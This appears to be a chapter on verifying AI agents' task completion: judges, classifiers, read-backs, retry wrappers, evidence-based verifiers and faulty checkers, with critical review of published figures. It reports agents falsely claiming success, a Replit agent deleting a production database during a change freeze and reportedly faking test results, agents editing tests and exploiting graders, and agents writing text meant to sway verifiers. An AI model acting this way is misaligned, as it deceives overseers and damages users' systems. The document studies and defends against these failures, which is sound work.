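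Much simpler programs did better than language-model judges. Advani trained classifiers that use no language model and instead weigh how often words and word pairs occur in a transcript. On tasks not in the training data, one of them scored 0.83. On AppWorld, a similar classifier that saw only the sequence of calls scored 0.95, while the best language-model judge scored 0.54.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, they rated those that closed with a confident message as considerably more complete than those that admitted failure. On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, long sequences of calls seemed to raise their ratings. The explanation based on confident language is probably incomplete, because the best judge still reached only 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's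 requests, the tool calls and their results.

The AppWorld comparison is also weaker than it looks. Its judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task in 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures. A perfect judge would answer "no" all 200 times, with no basis for scoring one group higher, so it would also end up near 0.5. The classifier had instead learned to predict which failed runs would end in a claim of success.

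A similar problem affects the figures for practical use. If an operator reviews the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, Advani reports that the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published numbers, as precision (the share of flagged runs that are false successes) times the flag rate, divided by the share found:

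- classifier: 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72 ≈ 7%
- judge: 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's advantage on tau2-bench, 0.83 to 0.64, still holds. But its advantage in a real review queue is probably smaller than 72 to 13.

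Half of the 10% of runs that the classifiers flagged were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69 and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to get back to around 0.8.

A classifier recognizes wording or sequences of calls that accompanied false claims in the past, but it doesn't check the system's state. If an agent handles order 4417 in the usual way but the $80 refund is missing from the refund table, the transcript may look like that of any successful run. Advani therefore recommends using classifiers to decide which runs to review first, and comparing claims directly with the system's state where more is at stake. The classifiers themselves depended on such comparisons, because the benchmarks had to check the final state of every run before anyone could label a claim as false.

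## How can a system check what an action changed?

An operator can check a live action against the system's state with a read-back, a read-only query run after the action to see whether its postcondition holds. The query changes nothing, so it is safe to repeat. Mansoor and colleagues list three ways to do it: read the database or API directly, poll it until the answers stop changing, or have a language model interpret the state when it is unstructured.

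### Reading back the refund

The shop should write the postcondition for order 4417 before the agent acts, because anyone who writes it afterwards can fit it to whatever the table contains. The postcondition requires exactly one refund for the order, totaling $80, and exactly one message to the customer.

The agent then sends the refund request with an idempotency key, which Mansoor and colleagues compute from four things:

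*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the period when it is made, such as a particular hour. A retry within that hour has the same key. But if a customer returns two $40 items and the agent issues two $40 refunds on the same order within the hour, the keys match and the provider ignores the second refund. If the agent recomputes the key after the hour ends, a retry gets a new key and the customer may be paid twice. It is safer to compute the key once, store it with the operation, and include something in the payload that distinguishes deliberate repeats, such as the number of the returned item.

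Next, the shop queries the authoritative system, the one whose records settle the question. That is the payment provider's refund table for the refund and the mail service's outbox for the message. The shop should not rely on a cached copy on its own server or on the agent's notes.

The check returns true, false or unknown. What the agent should do next depends on the answer and on what the query found:

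| What the query finds | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One $80 refund for order 4417 and one message | True | Stop |
| No refund, one second after the request | Unknown | Wait and query again |
| No refund, long after any update should be visible | False | Resend with the same key |
| A refund row with an empty amount | False | Repair the row or ask a person |
| Two $80 refunds | False | Ask a person |
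| Nothing, because the query timed out | Unknown | Query again |

Mansoor and colleagues insist that the verifier test every part of the postcondition, because checking only that a refund row exists would pass a refund with an empty amount or a duplicate refund.

The second row of the table accounts for changes that take time to become visible. An immediate read can miss a refund that went through. A check that can only return true or false would then return false, and the agent would send the refund again. If the check can also return "unknown", it can give that answer for a missing record until the usual delay has passed.

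"False" means only that the postcondition does not hold, and the action may still have changed something. Resending the request is a good response when the refund is missing, but a poor one when it is incomplete. For example, if the row exists with an empty amount, a provider that honors the key may treat the second request as already handled and leave the amount empty, while a provider that ignores the key may create a second row.

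### Verify before retry

Mansoor and colleagues put the check into a wrapper, a piece of code between the model and the tool. Their algorithm has a limit of *N* rounds and works as follows:

1. Send the action with its key.
2. Read the tool's response. If it is a success, report success. If it is a definite failure, report failure.
3. If the response is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait and run the verifier.
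4. If the verifier returns true, report success. If it returns unknown, start the next round at step 2. If it returns false, send the action again with the same key and start the next round.
5. When the rounds run out, report failure.

This handles the timeout well. After the connection drops, the wrapper waits, the query finds the $80 refund, and the customer is not paid twice. But the algorithm runs the verifier only when the response is ambiguous. If the tool returns 200 for a refund with an empty amount, the wrapper reports success at step 2 without checking the refund. It doesn't check definite failures either. If a support worker has already made the refund by hand and the system rejects the agent's attempt, the wrapper reports failure even though the customer has her money.

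The algorithm has another problem when *N* is 1, as it was in the experiment. After the verifier returns false, the wrapper sends the action again, but because the only round is over, it reports failure without reading the second result. It also reports an unknown outcome as a failure. These faults are in the printed algorithm, and the program that ran the experiment may not share them. They are easy to fix by running the verifier after every response, including the last, and letting the wrapper report "unknown".

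Accepting a success response without checking it is the most serious of these gaps, because current agents often do so too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 browser tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a deliberate fault from which a competent user could recover. In one family of faults, the server returned a success response but left its data unchanged. Six agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, met this kind of fault in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. An agent had to reread the data after saving to notice the fault.

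Some of those runs would also have failed on the normal site, so comparing the paired runs is more informative. On faults that mainly required verification, the agents' pass rates were 25 to 39 percentage points lower than on the normal site. Human participants, who attempted a smaller set of tasks, had a pass rate 10 points lower on such faults. The wrapper would not have helped the agents with these faults, since it also stops when it receives a success response.

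### Three hundred simulated runs

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with two tasks. In the customer task, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends one welcome message. In the invoice task, it updates an invoice row, creates a matching record and marks it as recorded. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the high level, the probability was 35% for a timeout after dispatch, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for a partial success and 10% for a conflict. At the low level, these probabilities were between 2% and 5%.

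Every agent used the same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The baseline agent retried after an error without checking anything, and the other used the wrapper with at most one retry. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

| Task and fault level | Success: retry only → wrapper | Duplicate effects: retry only → wrapper | *p* for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
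| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. Mansoor and colleagues write in their summary that the reduction in duplicates is significant in all settings, but two of their six *p*-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is a minor overstatement, because duplicates fell in all six settings and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that. The evidence for higher success is weaker. Only the customer task at the high fault level shows a significant improvement, though the invoice task left almost no room for improvement.

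The invoice results also show why an operator should count duplicates separately. At the high fault level, the baseline agent ended 96% of its invoice runs in the right final state but repeated a side effect in 76% of them.

The baseline was weak because its prompt instructed the agent to retry without checking the state and to omit idempotency keys. The other agent had both protections, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the keys. It also cannot show how often a current agent would check the state before retrying without instructions either way.

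The success figures for the customer task are also hard to interpret. At the high fault level, all 25 wrapper runs counted as successes, although 20% of them had duplicate effects and the task allows only one welcome message. The duplicates may have been in other steps, or the scorer may not have counted messages, since the printed postcondition omits them.

A separate test compared three versions of the agent on the customer task at the medium fault level. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, with a duplicate rate of about 42%. A version that checked after an ambiguous response but never retried succeeded in about 80%, with duplicates at about 20%. The full method succeeded in about 72%, with duplicates at about 28%. The difference between the last two versions may well be noise, but retries could plausibly do some harm, because each new attempt can meet a new fault. In this test,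 most of the benefit came from checking whether the action had already happened. An agent that never retries leaves a customer without her refund when the first request was lost, so this version suits cases where a person can handle the unfinished requests.

### Did anything else change?

The postcondition for order 4417 does not catch a mistaken refund on order 4418, so a complete check also has to cover what should have stayed the same. Yin and colleagues score their browser tasks this way. For the task of marking five unread invoice emails as read, the specification requires those five changes and forbids any change to other messages, so an agent that also marks a sixth email as read fails.

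Anyone who runs the websites an agent uses can compare the stored data before and after each run. In a working online shop, other people change the data at the same time, so a difference does not prove that the agent caused it. The agent may also have access only to a screen, not to the stored data.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, propose a check for that situation. Their system, TaskVM, represents a task by three sets of facts: the desired state, the facts to preserve, and the state observed on the screen. A task counts as done only under this condition:

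Valid(*T*) ⟺ (*S*<sub>observed</sub> ⊨ *S*<sub>desired</sub>) ∧ (*S*<sub>observed</sub> ⊨ *S*<sub>preserve</sub>)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". For the refund, the desired state would contain the $80 refund, and the facts to preserve might include the customer's address and the status of her other orders. A verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks whether these fields show the same values as before. If the agent made the refund but also changed the address, the task has failed.

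The verifier also applies witness predicates, which require visible evidence that the agent made the change. Without them, an agent that did nothing could pass because the desired state already existed, for instance if a support worker had issued the $80 refund an hour earlier. The difference would not matter to the customer, but it would matter to an auditor trying to find out what the agent did.

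In TaskVM, the verifier does not share the executing agent's conversation or reasoning. Both run on GPT-5.6, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation does not eliminate correlated errors.

One evaluation compared TaskVM with two ordinary computer-use agents on 36 tasks in simulated office, social and content apps. A separate program with access to the apps' internal data scored each run on up to ten conditions, such as whether the target fields had the right final values and whether the protected fields were unchanged. To pass, a run had to meet every condition that applied. TaskVM passed 21 tasks, an agent that acted directly passed 18, and one that planned first passed 17.

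The lead is too small to establish that TaskVM is better. In the published per-task results, TaskVM alone passed six tasks and the direct agent alone passed three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, though not all of the extra time went into verification. The direct agent often stopped before a web update had been saved, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighboring form fields. The two halves of the condition are meant to catch these two kinds of error.

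In another study, 37 people supervised replayed runs through TaskVM and through a chat window. They rated their trust at 5.54 out of 7 for TaskVM and 4.36 for the chat window. Yet with each interface, their corrections took effect by the scripted deadline in only 12 of 35 cases. Displaying checked state evidently makes people more confident, which is a reason to make sure the check is sound.

A check of the screen cannot confirm every change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a booking page that shows a new travel date does not prove that the airline has processed the refund. The check also covers only listed fields that appear on a screen, so it would miss the refund on order 4418 unless somebody had listed that order. A shop with access to the refund table can more simply query every refund that the agent's account has made since the task began and require that there be exactly one.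 That query would find the refund on order 4418 even if nobody had listed the order.

### Which observations count as evidence?

So far the read-back has been a single query to a trusted table, but with physical devices it is less obvious what to query and how many readings are enough. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that controls what agents may do with such devices. Each capability has a contract that specifies when an agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence would establish that effect, and what to do after an interruption.

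One contract requires an agent to heat a sample to between 79 and 81°C. The evidence must be three consecutive readings of the right sample, taken one second apart and no more than 20 seconds old. The readings must come from a different provider than the heater, whose acknowledgement does not count as evidence of the temperature.

The second reading must come from a different provider because a single fault in the heater could both stop it from heating and make it report that it had heated. To check that the providers differ, the system only compares their registered identities. Li and colleagues note that distinct identities do not guarantee separate physical sensors or statistically independent readings.

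The same standard is hard to meet for refunds. The payment provider both makes the refund and keeps the refund table, so the table is not independent evidence in this sense. The customer's bank would be a separate source, but a shop usually cannot query it, and the credit takes days to appear. The provider's table is probably good enough for an $80 refund, though the shop might wait for the bank statement if the transfer is large.

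Li and colleagues tested the rules on 20 prepared sets of readings for a heating step assumed to be complete. The test used no sensors. The system accepted eight sets at once and five more after asking for further readings. One of those five contained the same reading three times, which the system did not count as three readings. Six sets remained unverified, including one with correct temperatures from the wrong sample. The system could not evaluate the last set because the contract format lacked a field that the case required.

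Under the same rules, a missing or outdated reading does not show that the action failed. For simple yes-or-no states, the system permits a retry only if enough current readings contradict the intended effect and none supports it. The contract must also allow a repeat, taking into account anything the first attempt may have partly done. These conditions avoid the weakness in the verify-before-retry algorithm, which resends the action whenever the postcondition is false.

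### When a verified fact stops being true

An agent has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close it. It opens the cabinet, and a read-back confirms that the cabinet is open. Then somebody closes the cabinet before the agent has put the object in. The read-back was correct, but the agent can no longer rely on it.

Li and colleagues therefore keep two sets of verified facts. One is a permanent ledger of everything the system has established. The other contains only the facts it may still rely on, and a fact leaves this set when its evidence expires or a newer observation contradicts it. The system then treats a request to repeat an action according to what is known:

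- If current evidence shows that the first attempt failed, the agent may retry, provided the contract allows it.
- If the attempt worked but its effect has since been undone, and the next step needs that effect, the agent may restore it. This does not use up a retry.
- If nobody knows whether the attempt worked, the agent may only look again or stop.
- If the effect still holds, the system rejects the repeat.

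A refund that the bank returns after three weeks resembles the second case, since the refund was made and is no longer in effect. But the rule covers only states that an agent can safely restore, such as an open cabinet. It does not permit repeating an irreversible event, so a second refund would need its own approval.

Sometimes no check can settle the third case. Suppose the shop cannot read the outbox, the mail service ignores idempotency keys, and the reply to the agent's request has been lost. The agent then sees exactly the same thing whether or not the customer has her notice. The shop would like three guarantees: the agent never falsely claims to have finished, the customer never receives two notices, and she eventually receives one. Li and colleagues prove that the shop cannot guarantee all three under these conditions.

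If the first notice was lost, the agent can keep the third guarantee only by eventually sending another. But the agent cannot tell whether the first notice was lost or arrived, so it will also resend when the notice arrived, and the customer will get two. If it never resends, she may get none. Choosing at random whether to resend does not help, because an agent that is certain to resend eventually in one case is certain to do so in the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an old problem in computing. To avoid it, the shop needs a mail service with either a readable outbox or support for keys.

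Their system gives up the third guarantee. In three runs in a simulated home, an agent put an object into a container, but the simulator withheld the evidence that it had done so. The system blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually stopped without claiming success. The objects were in place, but the tasks were unfinished because the containers were still open. In three other runs, the simulator closed the container before the agent could use it. The system let the agent reopen it, and all three tasks succeeded.

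### Verify-before-retry against a stricter rival

Li and colleagues also compared their system with the verify-before-retry algorithm, which they reimplemented from its published form with *N* = 1. The test used a simulated device and 17 prepared situations, such as outdated evidence or an unavailable provider. The task could be completed properly in 14 of them. Every method received the same series of requests, and the test involved no language model.

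Both methods reached the goal in all 14. ADF-EA had acceptable evidence each time, while verify-before-retry had it in 12. Across all 17 situations, verify-before-retry carried out 11 repeats that the rules forbade, and ADF-EA carried out none. Forwarding every request produced 10 such repeats, so checking before retrying did not reduce them.

One reason is that the algorithm stores an uncertain outcome only while it is handling that call. If the agent asks for the same action again, the wrapper treats it as a new request and sends it. This is a weakness because an agent that revises its plan may well ask twice. But the comparison favors ADF-EA. Its developers chose the situations and scored them by the kind of rules their system enforces, and the simulated device ignored idempotency keys, which are half of the protection that Mansoor and colleagues propose. The developers also ran each situation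 only once.

Tests with language models gave similar results. In one, agents had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it, but half of the 18 runs in each group contained a fault that made this impossible. Without ADF-EA, agents using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and agents using GLM-5.3 each falsely claimed success in six runs. With ADF-EA, neither model did so in any valid run, and both still completed all nine feasible tasks. The DeepSeek agents needed 118 model calls with ADF-EA instead of 89, partly because they kept proposing actions that the system rejected.

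All of these environments were simulated, and the guarantees hold only if the contracts are correct. In an early version, the contracts did not specify which object an action should affect. The system caught every request with the wrong order, an exceeded budget or an unavailable provider, but let through all eight requests aimed at the wrong object. After the developers added the missing information, it rejected all 26 such requests in a new sample.

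## Who or what can judge whether a task succeeded?

A program can check a refund by looking up a row in a table, or a heated sample by reading its temperature, but many tasks have no single fact that a program can query. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to correct how its website calculates refunds on discounted orders. A customer who bought an $80 item at 10% off should get $72 back. No table shows whether the new code is right for every order, so someone or something has to judge it. The shop could rely on tests, the agent itself, a second model, or a verifier that has to produce evidence for its verdict.

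### When is a passing test evidence?

A test is a program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, it might call the refund function with a price of $80 and a discount of 10%, and check that it returns 72. The agent's confident tone cannot influence the comparison. But a pass is good evidence of success only under four conditions.

The tests must have run on the exact version the agent delivered. An agent may tidy up the code after the tests pass, so the result applies to an earlier version. The shop can rule this out by comparing the fingerprints of the tested and delivered files.

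Test output must come from the harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls, because someone who reads "all tests pass" in a chat window cannot tell a real result from an invented one. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. According to The Register that month, he also said the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false reports about its unit tests, which are tests of single pieces of code. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, but the account of the test results is Lemkin's own. Output captured by the harness can still be misleading, because an agent can run a command that merely prints "40 tests passed", so it is safer if the harness starts the tests itself.

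The agent must not have altered the tests. If it changes the expected answer from 72 to 80, the faulty code passes. The agent may do this without intending to cheat, because it believes the test is out of date. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that when an agent runs the tests in its own repository, the actor and the checker share an environment. They suggest protected tests, separate security reviews, or a person who reads the changes instead of the agent's summary.

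The tests must also cover the requirement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task whose tests did not. The agent had to write a fast routine that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix *A* and a matching vector *v*, so that *Av* = λ*v*. The official tests checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10. A speed test used 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers.

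One agent's solution passed these tests with a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. If the first row of the matrix is (*a*, *b*), the shortcut computes the vector as (*b*, λ − *a*), which is correct in exact arithmetic. Sun and colleagues' verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the shortcut fails. In that matrix, *a* is about −5.4 × 10²³ and differs from λ by less than 1. The computer's number format has gaps of about 67 million between numbers of that size, so λ − *a* comes out as zero and the vector is wrong.

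Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the grader. The input is so extreme that "ordinary rounding bug" seems at least as good a description. But the agent delivered the shortcut even after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix.

### Can the agent judge its own work?

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliable agents' own checks are. Agents built on ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. One task is to complete a mathematical proof so that it compiles. Three language models read each run, identified when the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded whether the agent's next checks showed an error. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and applied the official grader to determine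 whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, although their standard instructions did not tell them to. The checks showed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When they showed an error, the solution really was wrong 92.7% of the time. But only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right. Applied to 100 first solutions, the average rates give roughly these numbers:

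| | Checks showed an error | Checks showed no error |
|---|---|---|
| 68 wrong solutions | 42 | 26 |
| 32 right solutions | 3 | 29 |

Of the 55 solutions that passed the check, 29 were right, so passing raised the chance that a solution was right from about 32% to about 53%.

The reliability of a pass depends on the agent's skill as well as on its checks. Let *a* be the share of first solutions that are right, *p* the share of right solutions that pass, and *d* the share of wrong solutions in which the checks show an error. Then:

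P(right | passed) = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

For Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, *a* is 0.12, *p* is 0.93 and *d* is 0.70, so a result that passes has a 30% chance of being right. For GPT-5.5, *a* is 0.49, *p* is 0.92 and *d* is 0.50, and the chance is 64%. GPT-5.5's checks caught a smaller share of its errors, perhaps because a stronger model's errors are harder to find. Its passes were still more reliable because it made fewer errors. An operator should therefore judge the checks by *d* rather than by how often a pass is right.

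The study is generous to the agents in counting an error as detected whenever a check's output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent at first overlooks the contradiction. A pass can also be weak evidence of success, since confirming that a required file exists counts as one. Language models assigned the labels, which matched human-corrected labels in 77% to 87% of cases on a sample of 20 runs. The results cover only the first round of checks and only one harness.

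Checking still helped the agents. They repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, and their average success rate rose from 32% for the first complete solution to 57% at the end. Training can raise success rates further. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three small models by 10 to 17 percentage points.

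Another remedy is to control when an agent may claim success. In the experiment with mechanical parts, agents that had to see measurements of the final version before claiming success had 5 silent failures in 156 attempts, instead of 22. The harness does not reveal the permitted values or a verdict, so the agent itself has to compare the measurements with the specification.

Rodrigues and colleagues found that 96% of completion claims were true under this rule, compared with 64% when agents received no measurements. The figure was 68% when agents received the same measurements but could claim success before seeing those for the final version. The rule therefore seems to matter more than the measurements alone. The evidence on silent failures is weaker. There were 14 without the rule and 5 with it, a borderline difference (*p* = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly worse with the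 rule. For two models, the runs with and without the rule were also three months apart.

The rule makes the agent look at its result, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion. In one of the five remaining silent failures, a hole that should have run 30 millimeters through a bushing stopped after 15. The agent noted in its last message that the hole was half the required length, yet still said the task was complete.

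### Does a second model help?

A second model can judge work it didn't produce, but models that judged transcripts from tau2-bench and AppWorld gave weak results. Rodrigues and colleagues gave the judge more information. One copy of a model planned the part, another wrote the code, and a third checked the measured dimensions against the specification. Together they had 4 silent failures in 156 attempts, and 95.5% of their completion claims were true. The single agent with the measurement rule did just as well, with 96.0% of its claims true.

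The arrangement with the checker also finished less work. It claimed completion in 57% of attempts, compared with 81% for the single agent, and the checker held back 11 correct parts. In most failures, the coder never produced a valid solid. The researchers attribute this to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the original error messages. A separate judge added little here because the single agent already had to look at fresh measurements.

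Another difficulty is that many model judges output a score, which can rank one run above another but doesn't show which requirement the model examined or what it found. Sun and colleagues examined 180 runs scored by LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method in which a language model rates recorded runs from 0 to 1. Of those scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, so one run could rank above another by scoring 0.52 against 0.49.

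### Verifiers that must produce evidence

Some newer verifiers have to support each verdict with evidence that others can look up. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a system that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. Sauron can query both the final state and the trace, which is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

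In their example, a user asks an assistant to track her February spending and update the report on her house fund. The agent says it has updated the report. One of the 30 criteria is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. A model called the investigator searches the state and the trace in small queries. It finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved.

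To report this finding, the investigator has to submit each claim as a triple (*x*, *t*, ℓ), where *x* is the claim, *t* is the type of evidence and ℓ is its location. For the claim that the stored savings goal is $20,000, ℓ is `budget.house_fund.goal`. A separate component then fetches the content at that location. If the claim is exact, ordinary code compares the claimed value with the fetched one. If the claim needs interpretation, such as one about how the report explains the overspending, a second model receives only the claim and the cited passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim.

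If nothing is at the cited location, the component rejects the claim and returns the reason. The system accepts a verdict only when the accepted claims support it, and it stores those claims with the verdict so that a person can check them later.

If Sanayei and colleagues' system cannot determine within its budget whether a criterion is met, it marks the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but an operator has to read the note, because "unmet" can also mean "unknown".

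#### What the evidence adds

The researchers tested Sauron on 100 runs by one personal-assistant agent, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. They measured quality by F1, which combines the share of flagged criteria that were unmet with the share of unmet criteria that the verifier flagged. Sauron reached 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest rival, reached 0.92 and cost about 30% more; it inspects the final state but not the trace. A judge that read only the agent's response reached 0.65.

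The differences were larger when the researchers inserted faults into runs. Sauron detected 97% of the faulty runs and raised a false alarm on 2% of the matching clean runs. Even with the full trace, Gandalf detected 74% and raised a false alarm on 7%. The inserted faults included silent write failures, in which the agent's action leaves the state unchanged. Sauron detected all of these without a false alarm, while Gandalf with the trace flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. Gandalf had access to both sources but apparently did not compare them.

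Sanayei and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on a sample of 860 criteria. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the separate check of each claim lowered it by 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%. Looking at the right sources therefore contributed more to accuracy than checking each claim. The checks also give a reviewer evidence to inspect, a benefit that F1 does not measure.

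All of those runs were by Claude Opus 4.8 and came from the researchers' own collection. On TRAIL, a separate benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors in the larger part of the data, compared with 55% for the best rival, at about twice the cost. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still mislead the parts of the verifier that use a language model by writing text meant to influence it.

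#### A verdict of "unverified"

Sun and colleagues built a verifier that can leave a claim unresolved. It works in these steps:

1. A program fingerprints every recorded tool call and result. A model then lists the claims on which the agent's result depends, and links claims about what happened to those records.
2. Another model writes the conditions for success using only the task and information about the starting state. It cannot see the agent's work, so an agent that has quietly reduced its goal to "the provided tests pass" cannot influence the conditions.
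3. A critic looks for a situation that meets all the conditions although the task has failed, or one that breaks a condition although the task has succeeded.
4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews the evidence.
5. An ordinary program computes the verdict from the reviewed results.

Each condition specifies whether recorded tool calls are enough to settle it or whether the verifier must inspect the delivered files and programs. This is the distinction between a tool's response and its effect. If all the evidence for the final result comes from recorded calls, the verdict is "unverified". A crashed check never counts in the agent's favor, and if the check was necessary, the verdict is also "unverified". The verdict is "partial" if every check that could run succeeded but some could not run.

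The researchers tested the system on 445 recorded runs, five for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, the verifier had to choose a run that had passed the official tests. It received credit for 80 of the 89 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier received credit for 74 with the same underlying model, and its best published result, with a different model, corresponds to about 78.

The scoring method may explain part of this lead. A verifier received credit if any of its top-ranked runs, including ties, had passed. A verifier that gave all five runs the same verdict would therefore have scored 86, the maximum. A system with five possible verdicts probably produces more ties than one with finely graded scores.

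A second experiment does not have this problem. The verifier checked an agent's claims while the agent worked and returned any counterexamples. With this help, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The work took about ten times as long, and each task ran only once under each condition. The experiment also cannot show how many more tasks the agent would have solved with the extra time alone.

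Sun and colleagues examined six selection tasks that their verifier got wrong although a passing run was available. In two, it verified a faulty run because its checks relied on the state the agent had left behind. In two others, it applied a clause of the task too literally and rejected the only passing run. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks and marked every run "unverified", so an operator would at least know that the question was still open.

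### When the checking program is wrong

The official graders that the studies above treat as the truth are programs that people write, and they have errors too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited checkers, the programs that decide whether simulated robots have completed their tasks. A language model wrote down what each instruction required and, separately, what the checker's code accepted. It then proposed up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree, and built them in the simulator. The unmodified checker gave a verdict on each situation, and another model, which never saw the code, judged from images whether the robot had done what the instruction required.

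Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, in which the checker accepts an incomplete task. In the other 21, the checker rejects a completed one. (Song and colleagues call these silent failures, the term that Rodrigues and colleagues use for false completion claims.)

In one task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The checker accepts the task when the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper has received the command to open. In the audit, it reported success while the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand, because it checked the command instead of the position of the fingers. Another checker rejects a robot that picks up two bottles as instructed, because the checker also requires the bottles to be at the center of the table.

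The benchmarks' developers could easily miss such errors. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, confirms that a scripted expert passes the checker, but this tests only one correct way of doing the task. Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by measuring physical contact, matching the conditions to the instructions, and requiring success to last one second. The repairs changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a given robot-control model's runs. Some defects may remain, since the audit tried only a few situations per task and relied on a model to judge the images.

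Rodrigues and colleagues found similar errors in their own grader. An early version accepted an 8 mm thick plate with holes only 5 mm deep, because it did not check how deep the holes were. When they tightened the grader and regraded 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The old version had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set.

Some disagreements come from ambiguity in what the task requires. The specification for one bracket allowed two readings of its base depth, 40 mm or 48 mm. The grader used one and the human expert who audited it used the other, which accounted for 10 of their 14 disagreements over 81 parts. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed the 65 criteria on which Sauron's verdicts differed from people's, and all but three of the differences were about how to read the criterion. Better evidence cannot settle these cases,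 and someone has to decide what the task requires.

The false success rates reported earlier also depend on grading programs, so errors of this kind could make those rates too high or too low. An operator's own checks can have the same kinds of errors. Before relying on a refund check, the shop could test it on prepared cases, including a duplicate refund, a refund with no amount, and a correct refund made in an unusual way.

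### What makes a judge independent?

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, for signs of an independent validator, meaning a checker that was separate from the component that acted or used a meaningfully different source of evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically count. Only 4 documents clearly showed such a checker, and 36 showed one partially. The sample was not representative and one person did most of the coding, so these counts describe only what the documents show and do not measure how often deployed systems have independent validators.

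Independence can take at least four forms, and a judge may have some without the others.

A judge with a separate context has not read the agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to accept the agent's assumptions. In Sun and colleagues' work, the model that writes the success conditions is independent in this way. But a reviewer with a separate context may still have only the agent's summary to judge from.

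A judge with a separate source of evidence can find errors that do not appear in the agent's account. For the refund code, this evidence could be a set of past orders for which an accountant has worked out the correct refunds. The experiments suggest that separate evidence matters most. Access to the trace raised Sauron's F1 five times as much as the separate checking of claims did, and a single agent that had to look at new measurements made true claims as often as a team with its own checker.

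A judge from a separate provider is less likely to share the agent's weaknesses. All six model roles in Sun and colleagues' verifier ran on the same model, so an error in how that model reads a task could affect the conditions, the checks and the review. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which language models favored their own output, but they did not systematically test whether verifiers favor agents from their own model family. Changing the provider does not help if the judge and the agent read the same false record.

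Finally, a judge should not gain from a particular verdict. If a vendor charges the shop for each completed task and also decides which tasks are complete, it has a reason to be lenient. Similarly, when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards during training, an agent can learn to get favorable verdicts without doing the task better. None of the experiments above varied the judge's incentives, so they cannot show how much those incentives matter.

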